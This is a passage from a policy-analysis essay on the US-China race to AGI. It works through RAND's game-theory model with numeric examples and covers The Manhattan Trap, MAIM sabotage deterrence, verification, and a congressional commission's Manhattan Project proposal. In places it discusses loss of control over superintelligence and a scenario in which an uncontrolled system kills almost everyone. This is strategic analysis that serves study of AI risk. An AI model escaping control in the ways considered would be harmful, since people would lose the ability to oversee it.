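So in this model a country should always race against a racing rival. Against a cautious rival, it should race only if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. In that case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a coordination game, in which joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, meaning that neither country could do better by changing course alone. Both countries prefer joint restraint, but each will choose it only if it is confident that the other will too.

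### A worked example

Suppose a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating a racing one, so *x* = 0.3. The table gives one country's payoffs in three cases, in arbitrary units.

| | Modest prize | Winner takes nearly all | Winner takes nearly all, more danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*, *B* | 100, 40 | 125, 5 | 125, 5 |
| *c* | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Gain from racing, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) | 12 | 24 | 24 |
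| Both cautious | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Races alone | 62 | 69 | 49 |
| Cautious alone | 38 | 21 | 1 |
| Both race | 50 | 45 | 25 |

With the modest prize, the gain from racing is 12 and the loss is 20, so a country that trusts its rival to be cautious should be cautious too, which gets it 70 instead of 62. In the game that racers describe, the winner takes nearly everything and the gain rises to 24. Racing against a cautious rival is then worth 69 and joint restraint only 65, so both countries race and end up with 45 each.

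Raising *c* to 40 makes joint restraint stable again, because racing alone yields 49 instead of 65. But it doesn't stop a race that has already begun, because a country whose rival is racing gets 25 if it races too and 1 if it holds back.

The cost *c* is an expected cost, so it depends on how much people think racing raises the chance of disaster. If a disaster would cost 400 and racing makes it 5 percentage points more likely, *c* is 20. At 10 percentage points, *c* is 40. With the winner-takes-all prize, an official who estimates 5 points faces a prisoner's dilemma, and one who estimates 10 faces a coordination game.

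Governments also act on the prize they expect, which may be bigger than the real one. Suppose the true payoffs are 100 and 40, but a scenario convinces both governments that they are 125 and 5. Both then race and get 50 each, when they could have had 70. Mateusz describes a possible result in practice, a standoff like the Cold War between two heavily armed powers, neither able to dominate the other.

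A large prize also gives a country little reason to race if haste doesn't help it win. If a cautious country has a 45% chance against a racing one, the gain from racing for the winner-takes-all prize falls from 24 to 6. Abraham and colleagues mention that this could happen if a racing country has small accidents and public anger stalls its program.

Racers can also argue that *c* is small even if AGI is very dangerous, because *c* is only the danger that racing adds. *Against racing to AGI* gives their reasoning, which is that safety researchers may need more capable AI systems both to study and to help with the research. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research, and a country gains less from caution than it seems to.

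### If the danger depends on who wins

In RAND's model, both countries suffer the harm *c* if either races, even when the cautious one builds AGI first. This assumption fits a danger like war, which could break out during the race whoever was winning, better than it fits loss of control. If the only AGI comes from a careful project, a rival's carelessness shouldn't make it uncontrollable.

The following variation is this reference's own, and RAND did not propose it. Suppose the two countries pay *c* only if the AGI that somebody actually builds came from a racing country. A cautious country facing a racing rival now escapes the cost whenever it wins, so it gets *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − (1 − *x*)*c*. If it races as well, it gets 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*, as before. Restraint is then the better reply to a racing rival when

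*xc* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

With *x* = 0.3 and the winner-takes-all prize, this means 0.3*c* > 24, so *c* must exceed 80. If a disaster meant a loss of 400, racing would have to make one more than 20 percentage points more likely. A country that believed racing raised the risk by that much should hold back even if it was certain its rival would race. If *c* is below about 34, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and between 34 and 80 it is a coordination game.

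Holding back while the other country races makes sense here only because the cautious country still has a fair chance of winning. If *x* were 0.1, *c* would have to be more than 480 for holding back to be worthwhile, because the racer's AGI would almost certainly come first and the cautious country would suffer the consequences regardless. The model can't test Aschenbrenner's claim that a country far enough ahead can be careful and still win, because it assumes the two countries are equal.

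### Limits of the model, and what happens if the game repeats

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge many simplifications. The countries in their model have the same payoffs and know it, although real governments may disagree about the danger. If the United States thinks *c* is 40 and China thinks it is 10, China will race for the winner-takes-all prize, and the United States will then want to race too. They also assume that AGI is certain to arrive, leave out private companies and other countries, and keep *c* the same whether one country races or both do. Finally, they assume that being first is better than being second, though a country that copied the winner cheaply might do better.

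They also work out a repeated version, in which the countries choose again every round. In each round there is a probability *p* that nobody builds AGI. In that case the two countries collect their returns from ordinary AI and play again. Suppose both agree to be cautious, and each will race forever if it ever sees the other racing. If ordinary AI pays the same at either pace, their condition for the agreement to hold simplifies to

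*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

The new term, 1 − *p*, is the chance that AGI arrives in the same round that a country starts cheating, before its rival has responded. In the winner-takes-all example with *c* = 20, the countries would race if they could choose only once. But if AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving in each round, the right side falls from 24 to 2.4, and restraint is stable by a wide margin. Returns from ordinary AI could strengthen the agreement if joint caution is more profitable than joint racing, or weaken it if racing while the other country holds back is very profitable. In either case, countries must be able to detect cheating in order to punish it.

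### The Manhattan Trap

In RAND's model, a bigger prize doesn't change the danger, and Abraham and colleagues leave a link between the two for future work. Katzke and Futerman had already argued for such a link in *The Manhattan Trap*, dated December 2024. They grant the racers' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that if these premises are true, racing must be extremely dangerous.

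One danger is preventive war. If American superintelligence would cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, since by assumption nothing could deter the United States afterwards. China might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. *The Manhattan Trap* considers three ways the United States could race without running this risk:

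- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
- The United States might keep its progress secret, which would be difficult because the project would need enormous data centers, a great deal of electricity and a long supply chain.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the comfortable lead that is supposed to pay for safety work.

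Theft makes the problem worse, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the model, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

This is a good argument about motive, but states often tolerate threats they have a motive to remove. The Soviet Union responded to the American nuclear monopoly by spying and building its own bomb, not by attacking. A Chinese government that expected to catch up in the same way might also wait.

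A system that could defeat the armies of every great power could also defeat the country that built it, so it is hard to dispute that a bigger military advantage makes the consequences of losing control worse. *The Manhattan Trap* also argues that a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely. To get so far ahead of every other army and AI system, a project would have to improve very quickly, which would leave its researchers little time to develop new control methods as the old ones stopped working. A slow, steady lead could in theory produce the same dominance with more time for safety. Katzke and Futerman think this less likely, because rivals would see it coming and interfere, or would acquire the technology themselves as it spread. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

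The remaining danger is that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would hold too much power at home. A race makes this worse because the project has to move quickly and in secret, which leaves the public no time to decide what limits the system should have. This may not deter the officials who decide whether to race, since some of them would hold that power.

*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, which RAND calls a coordination game. In its example, a country gets 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. (The paper's table fits its argument only if the column country's payoff comes first in each pair.) Holding back here means not building superintelligence at all, whereas in RAND's model the cautious country still builds AGI, only more carefully.

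RAND's formula shows roughly how much the danger has to grow for this conclusion to hold. Going from the modest prize to the winner-takes-all prize raised the gain from racing from 12 to 24. If the same change raised *c* from 20 to anything above 24, joint restraint would remain stable. Racing can gain a country at most half of *A* − *B*, the gap between winning and losing, because at best it turns an even chance of winning into a certainty. If *c* is larger than that, a country that trusts its rival should hold back however much racing would help it win.

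### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a government could have a selfish reason to give up superintelligence, and don't claim that it would do so for humanity's sake. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it is about to build. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States stops, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, despite a one in ten chance of human extinction. But if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the same government should stop.

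Under the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, holding back requires very little trust in the rival. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, a country can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *q* is more than one in nine. This fits the paper's claim that even very imperfect inspections could keep both countries out of a race.

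RAND's payoffs are more demanding. Racing gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) whatever its rival does, but it adds *c* to the country's costs only if the rival is holding back. So a country should hold back if

*q* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*

For the winner-takes-all prize with *c* = 40, a government has to be at least 60% sure of its rival. With *c* = 240, it needs to be only 10% sure. With *c* = 20, the right side is 1.2, so no amount of trust would be enough. Katzke and Futerman are right that imperfect inspections would be enough if racing is as dangerous as they think. But a government that thought the danger only slightly outweighed the gain would want to be nearly certain of its rival.

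### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the same premise but relies much less on trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would threaten to sabotage the rival's project, and do so if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would be in danger whether or not its rival could control a superintelligence, so it wouldn't need to work out which was true.

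A state's attacks might escalate from secretly corrupting a training run to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centers, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* denies that it is advocating attacks and compares itself to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence. But Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that *Superintelligence Strategy* both predicts that states will behave this way and recommends making the resulting standoff more stable.

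In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make recommendations meant to turn improvised sabotage into something more like deterrence. They say states should discuss which activities they would attack, make the escalation ladder clear in advance, avoid fortifying their data centers in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation, and work towards inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

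In RAND's model, sabotage would work by raising *x*, a cautious country's chance of winning against a racer. If the cautious country can take away most of the racer's head start, *x* rises towards 0.5 and the gain from racing shrinks, however large the prize is. In the winner-takes-all example, removing three quarters of the head start would raise *x* from 0.3 to 0.45 and cut the gain from 24 to 6, well below a *c* of 20. Each country would then need to be only a little over 30% sure that its rival would hold back, whereas before no amount of trust was enough. But sabotage could also start a war, so relying on it may increase the danger for both countries.

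### Would the threat work?

Critics doubt that sabotage could stop a determined country. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for RAND, raises objections to the proposal. Mazarr later summarized one of them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point about cyberattacks. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

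Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI is an unusually easy target. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Its supply chain is fragile, and security at most labs is poor. These points make long delays believable, but they don't show that an attacker could permanently end a program.

A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman and colleagues observe that a country that gives in to the threat loses its AI program, which is about the worst that sabotage would do to it anyway, so it might as well race. MIRI argues that a prize as large as world domination would make countries willing to put up with a lot of sabotage. A threat strong enough to stop them would probably have to include attacks on things they value besides AI, which would be much more likely to lead to war.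 The premise of a decisive advantage therefore both supports and undermines MAIM, because it gives a country a strong reason to sabotage its rival and gives the rival an equally strong reason to continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of attack is useful even against a country that refuses to stop. Such a country would have to spend money protecting its data centers, which would slow its research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods if it knew they would provoke an attack. If it went ahead anyway, its rivals would at least have clear evidence of its intentions.

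The critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks's main example is a large number of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. MIRI considers this dangerously late, because a fully automated project might be very close to superintelligence. A country could also automate its research gradually, never giving its rival an obvious moment to strike. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger is an unmistakable nuclear attack.

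In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice if the grid failed, while a company could automate its research without any outsider knowing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the people who proposed MAIM admit.

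Poor visibility could make the threat of sabotage dangerous as well as weak. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Mazarr, worry about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country watches the other obsessively and may attack over a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja think this danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would exist even without a doctrine of sabotage. That is a fair reply if governments already believe a decisive advantage is possible, but if they don't, a doctrine of preparing for one could create the fear it is meant to manage.

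Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. The estimate has three parts:

1. There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, there is a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks serious enough to cause such a delay.
3. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

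The product of these estimates is about 25%. They are one person's rough guesses, and Delaney notes that the steps influence one another. China would be less likely to attack, for instance, if it expected the United States to retaliate hard. Still, on these figures a country that raced would run a substantial risk of attack, and a country that relied on sabotage to stop its rival would probably fail.

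Mazarr would rather have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while each protects its own by dispersing and fortifying its data centers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient as an alternative to an all-out race. Protecting AI programs in this way is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on both countries remaining vulnerable. If the gap between first and second place is small, as Mazarr expects, fortifying data centers should calm both sides. But if China believed that superintelligence would be decisive and saw American data centers becoming harder to attack each month, it would have a reason to strike soon.

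### Cheating and verification

The best reply in favor of racing is Aschenbrenner's objection to a safety treaty, that a country might need only a few months of secret work to win. The repeated version of RAND's game gives some idea of when he would be right. With a winner-takes-all prize, *c* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, cheating is rational only if there is more than a five in six chance that AGI arrives before the rival notices and responds. But a country that races in secret might be almost certain to win. In that case *x* is close to 0, the gain from racing is 60, and a one in three chance is enough. Even this understates the case for cheating, because the model puts the two countries level again once both are racing, whereas a real cheater would keep its head start.

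A lot depends on how long an intelligence explosion would take compared with how long it would take to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss an objection from David Abecassis, who thinks AI systems doing their own research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. They respond that most projections put an intelligence explosion at months to years. If Abecassis is right, inspections twice a year would be too infrequent to catch one in time.

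*The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful about arms control. It draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also tend to expose military secrets. Inspections work best for technologies that are easy to tell apart from civilian ones and that the rest of the economy doesn't depend on. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both. It would need the largest data centers in the world, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on superintelligence because it doesn't exist yet. They concede that inspections would get harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power.

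MIRI's criticisms of MAIM also count against this hope. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, so a company could come close to automated research just by improving a commercial product. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they keep finding ways to get better performance from models they have already trained. An inspector could count every chip in a data center and still not know whether the chips were being used to serve customers or to design the next model.

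For this reason MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Those activities are easier to see, and a country that broke the rules would still be far from having a superintelligence, so its rivals would have more time to respond. But everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI, which makes it harder to persuade governments to accept the agreement.

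Getting inspectors in is another problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give countries the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a country can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see. Ordinary espionage might provide some of that visibility at first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to spy on each other's AI programs regardless, and think deterrence would give them a reason to accept formal inspections later.

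Mateusz notes that advocates of racing also commonly say China will race whatever the United States does. In RAND's model, a country that is sure of this should race too. But *Against racing to AGI* argues that nobody can be sure, and that a country's own behavior affects what its rival does. An American crash program would make a Chinese one more likely, while an offer of mutual inspections might make it less likely. The United States could lose ground while it waited for an answer to the offer, possibly very little if AGI was still years away, but a great deal if an intelligence explosion had already begun.

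## Who has called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and on what evidence?

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended that the government race China to AGI. Whether racing makes sense depends heavily on what China is going to do, but the commission published very little evidence about China's plans.

### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect American security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members. The commission holds hearings and reports every year, but it can only advise. According to Tong's Reuters story, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, it is known for hawkish proposals.

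The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, makes 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The commission suggested that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data center companies. It also suggested that the secretary of defense give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, which is for programs of the highest national priority, according to The Decoder. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before commercial orders and lower-rated military orders, so an AGI project with this rating could get chips or electrical equipment ahead of almost any other buyer.

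The recommendation has no budget, timetable, site or designated leader, and neither of the two steps concerns safety.

It is also unclear what the program would build. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to a definition of superintelligence. A program that stopped at AGI would produce very capable software workers, while one that went on to superintelligence would be trying to build the kind of system that kills almost everyone in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

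### How the commissioners defended it

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He added that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change often shift the balance of power. The story quotes no evidence for his claim about China.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, made a stronger claim about the stakes. He said at a hearing on the report that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). This falls slightly short of a decisive strategic advantage for China, since a country can be permanently weaker than its rival without being at its mercy. But it has the same implication for policy, that second place is unacceptable and the loss cannot be reversed.

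A few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Axios interviewed Kuiken and Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice chair. Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. He did not want to rely on the intelligence community to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

This is a reasonable argument for preparing early, since intelligence agencies do miss things and a large program takes years to set up. But it is a poor argument for racing, because it would apply no matter what China was doing. In RAND's model, a country that is unsure of its rival should weigh the odds, and Kuiken's rule leaves out that step.

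Axios also asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that most people would want the US government to have the capability, and said, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He acknowledged that the country would have to confront risks along the way, but he mostly addressed which government should have AGI rather than whether anybody could control it. Schriver said he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

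Kuiken described both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as contracts with industry, and he left the details of the AGI project to the executive branch. A "Manhattan Project-like program" could then just mean very large government orders from existing AI companies. Aschenbrenner, who had predicted a government AGI project five months before the commission's report, expected something much closer to the original Manhattan Project, with the core researchers at a secure site.

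### Other calls for a Manhattan Project

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to work on technology competition with China, went further than the commission. Its January 2025 memo for the incoming President, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, calls for several "Manhattan-styled programs" running in parallel. The memo argues that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did, so the country could afford more than one attempt.

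The memo proposes a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, commanded by a general and overseen by the President's AI czar. A military site would get permits faster and give the government ready access to the results. The memo also proposes a six-month steering committee like the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, which helped start work on radar and the atomic bomb, and a national infrastructure bank to finance data centers and power.

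The memo also recommends that the National Security Council prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that other countries turn into weapons against the United States, such as AI systems for biological weapons, cyberattacks and propaganda. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt co-wrote soon afterwards, describes broader sabotage, in which states attack a rival's project before it can be used. The paper also argues against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would be likely to respond to one with threats or sabotage. A few months earlier, a think tank that Schmidt founded had called for several Manhattan Projects.

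The memo's main argument is economic, though it uses the language of dominance throughout. It presents AGI as the next general-purpose technology after electrification and digitization. It also treats AGI as arriving in levels, with the next due in 2025, and cites a blog post by OpenAI's Sam Altman and an article by the think tank's own president, Ylli Bajraktari. If AGI comes in levels and some of them are already here, an "AGI competition" is hard to distinguish from ordinary competition over AI. The memo doesn't discuss loss of control, and its phrase "safe and controllable" describes the AGI that a Chinese institute hopes to build.

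Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, used the analogy even more loosely. In February 2025, he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which dates from the original project (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. Neither statement mentions AGI or proposes a program to build it. They show that the comparison had become popular with senior officials, and the White House later used it for its Genesis Mission. But someone can see the AI race as a second Manhattan Project without believing that AGI would give anybody control of the world.

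### Is China racing to AGI?

On the day the commission published its report, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched its nearly 800 pages for support for Helberg's claim. Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages making the recommendation, and no evidence that China was racing to build it.

The chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), supports this. Its roughly 25 pages on AI cover chips, computing power, models, data, talent and military uses, but do not mention AGI. Much of what the commission describes is China trying to catch up and modernize its economy. The United States was ahead in advanced chips, cloud computing and AI models. One estimate put Chinese chip companies about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese AI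 companies were at least two years behind American ones. China's "AI+" initiative was about using AI in the rest of the economy. The commission also thought Chinese censorship rules, which require companies to test their models on tens of thousands of questions, might hold those models back.

The commission does not claim to have found a Chinese AGI program, but a defender of its recommendation could cite parts of the chapter that make one easy to imagine. China has run national technology programs before, including Project 596, which produced its first atomic bomb in 1964. Chinese commentators called AlphaGo's defeat of the country's best Go player in 2017 a "Sputnik moment", and a national AI plan followed two months later. The Chinese military was also buying AI for drones and surveillance.

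The commission received classified briefings, and it puts some of what it learns from them in a classified annex. The annex could contain evidence of a secret Chinese program that the public report omits. But Kuiken's comments to Axios suggest it does not, since he argued that the country should not wait for such intelligence.

Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and helped justify a large military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens. The comparison is a fair warning that an unsupported claim can drive policy. But the missile gap was a claim about who was ahead, while Helberg's claim was about what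 China intended. The commission agreed that the United States was ahead in AI. Satellites could settle the missile argument by counting, but a government can change its intentions without building anything a satellite would notice for some time.

Lovely also listed technical mistakes. The commission refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the chapter, which is worrying in a document that proposes a national crash program. But they have little bearing on whether the proposal is right. One reader replied to Lovely that a person can get many details wrong and still be correct that AGI would be enormously important.

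The same reader made a better objection, about Lovely's evidence for China's intentions. Lovely had relied partly on China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He argued that its targets, which included an AI industry worth one trillion yuan and a system of AI laws and ethical rules, were ordinary industrial ambitions. The reader answered that the plan is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately want now, because almost everyone has changed their mind about AI since 2017. If China had decided to race, it would probably have decided recently and might not have announced it. Lovely accepted that the plan was not the best evidence, but thought it significant that a commission with every reason to look for a Chinese race to AGI had not produced any evidence of one.

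The Special Competitive Studies Project did offer some evidence. Its memo names two Chinese institutions with an "open ambition to achieve AGI", the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It also cites China's goal of leading in AI by 2030, with a footnote to the same 2017 plan. The two institutes are better evidence than anything in the commission's report, because they show that Chinese researchers with government support are working towards something they call AGI. The memo gives no figures for their budgets or computing power, so it is hard to tell whether they are evidence of a national race or only of two institutes' stated ambitions.

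Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission itself, that the Chinese term often translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers to broadly capable AI, without the comparison to human intelligence. When Americans read in translation about Chinese plans for "AGI," those plans may therefore be for factory software.

Luong's paper is the most useful evidence on Chinese policy because it is recent and comes from the commission's own staff. According to the paper, the Chinese government wants to win through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than a single breakthrough model. Chinese companies release their models openly and charge little for them, and factories, logistics networks and robots that use the models produce data for improving them. China's State Council made widespread adoption the center of its AI policy in August 2025.

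Luong cites an estimate that four American companies made at least $350 billion in AI-related capital investments in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another estimate for China was $98 billion. The largest American training run in the paper's comparison for 2025 used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one. If the Chinese government believed that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, it would presumably want bigger computing clusters.

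China might want them but be unable to build them. American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips, and Luong leaves open whether China's approach reflects a preference or an adaptation to necessity. If it is an adaptation, China could change course once it had enough chips. So the public evidence up to early 2026 suggests that China was competing hard in AI without making AGI the aim of a national crash program, but it is weaker evidence of what China would do with more computing power.

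Luong's findings also weaken the case for the original recommendation. If China's advantage comes from putting cheap AI into its factories, an American program to build AGI would do little to counter it, unless AGI proved as decisive as Kuiken thinks.

### Did a scenario inspire the proposal?

The timing would allow it, since the commission's report covers events up to October 11, 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*.

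But no link to AI scenarios can be shown. The chapter's discussion of AI does not mention *Situational Awareness* or any other scenario, and Helberg, Kuiken and Schriver did not mention one in these news reports and interviews. The Special Competitive Studies Project's footnotes do not cite *Situational Awareness* either. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, too late to have influenced either document. In a forum discussion of the news, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project style AI*, a commenter brought up *Situational Awareness* because Ivanka Trump had shared it online, but the commenter was speculating about whom the essay might influence in future.

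Kuiken told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which suggests he may have picked up the idea from the AI industry. OpenAI and other companies had been saying for years that they intended to build AGI. The Manhattan Project is such a familiar example of a government crash program that several people could have thought of it independently.

### The Einstein-Szilard letter

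In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that helped start the US atomic bomb program. The letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warned that a uranium chain reaction might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. It asked the government to keep in touch with physicists and help speed up their experiments.

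*Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, an online essay about how people talk about AI, credits the letter with initiating the Manhattan Project, which is too simple given how slowly the government started. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on Szilard and the nuclear analyst Daniel Ellsberg, argues more carefully that the United States probably would not have rushed to build the bomb if many scientists had not advocated it and volunteered to work on it. Those scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, since a project costing 0.4% of GDP would have been harder to justify in peacetime. Germany never came close to building a bomb. By 1945 Szilard was organizing a petition about the weapon's use, which its signers worried could lead to an arms race.

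Einstein and Szilard wanted their letter to make the government act on the possibility of a bomb, and Roosevelt understood that. *AI 2027* warns against a race, so a president who responded to it by ordering one would be going against its advice. *Situational Awareness* is closer to the letter, since Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach AGI first.

An atomic bomb also differs from a superintelligence in having no goals, so an American bomb would have given some protection if Germany had been about to build one, whereas an American superintelligence that escaped control would protect nobody. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was private, but anyone in Beijing can read *Situational Awareness* or the commission's report.

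### What the analogy gets wrong

In a September 2026 article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over dozens of others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. It influences people on both sides of the debate, since advocates of international AI governance also borrow from nuclear treaties and inspection agencies.

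Gibbons finds the analogy useful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a launch order does its damage directly and within minutes, while a released model does it later, through people who use it, perhaps to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Customers can also improve a released model, whereas the public never had access to the bomb. Gibbons thinks the US government needs time and space to deal with these threats, and a crash program would leave it with less of both.

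The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison on different grounds. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, he argues that people reach for historical comparisons in uncertain times because the stories they choose end well. In this case, the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War. Someone who calls AI the new Manhattan Project implies a similar ending without arguing for it. In *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"* (2026), a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Tooze adds that AI came out of private companies and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising, which has no parallel at Los Alamos.

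In the original Manhattan Project, the government gathered scientists to create something that did not exist. In AI, private companies already have the scientists and are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The government program proposed by the commission would mostly add money, priority access to supplies, and perhaps secrecy. It would also make AGI an official national goal. That change might matter most to China, which until then could have regarded American AGI research as a commercial venture.

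### Race talk as a hazard

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, described three dangers. Talk of an AI race can make countries feel insecure and discourage them from cooperating, even if no race follows. An actual race can lead developers to cut corners on safety and can increase the risk of conflict. If somebody won, power would be concentrated in the winner's hands. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 follow-up, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, argued that the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence was weak and that American talk of one could help cause it.

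If the race is a trust dilemma, a Chinese official who reads that a US commission's top recommendation is to race for AGI should expect less restraint from the United States. If he then recommends a Chinese program, American hawks will have the evidence that was missing in 2024. The reader who disagreed with Lovely about the 2017 plan agreed with him on this, and thought that China was probably still deciding whether to race, partly based on American attitudes.

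Talk of a race can also change what risks people at home will accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls weakened AI risk thresholds a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in its subtitle. It notes that American nuclear researchers devised the first risk-analysis frameworks during the Cold War, while the country was trying to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and argues that AI models in defense systems should also have to meet established risk thresholds. The commission's recommendation invokes the urgency of the Manhattan Project but leaves out the safety engineering that followed it.

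The harm done by race rhetoric is hard to measure. China has many other reasons to distrust American intentions, including chip export controls that began two years before the commission's report, and its leaders can see for themselves how much American companies spend on AI. If China were already racing in secret, softer language from Washington would not stop it. The case against such rhetoric is therefore strongest if China has not yet decided whether to race, which the commission did not investigate.

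## How have defense readers taken these scenarios?

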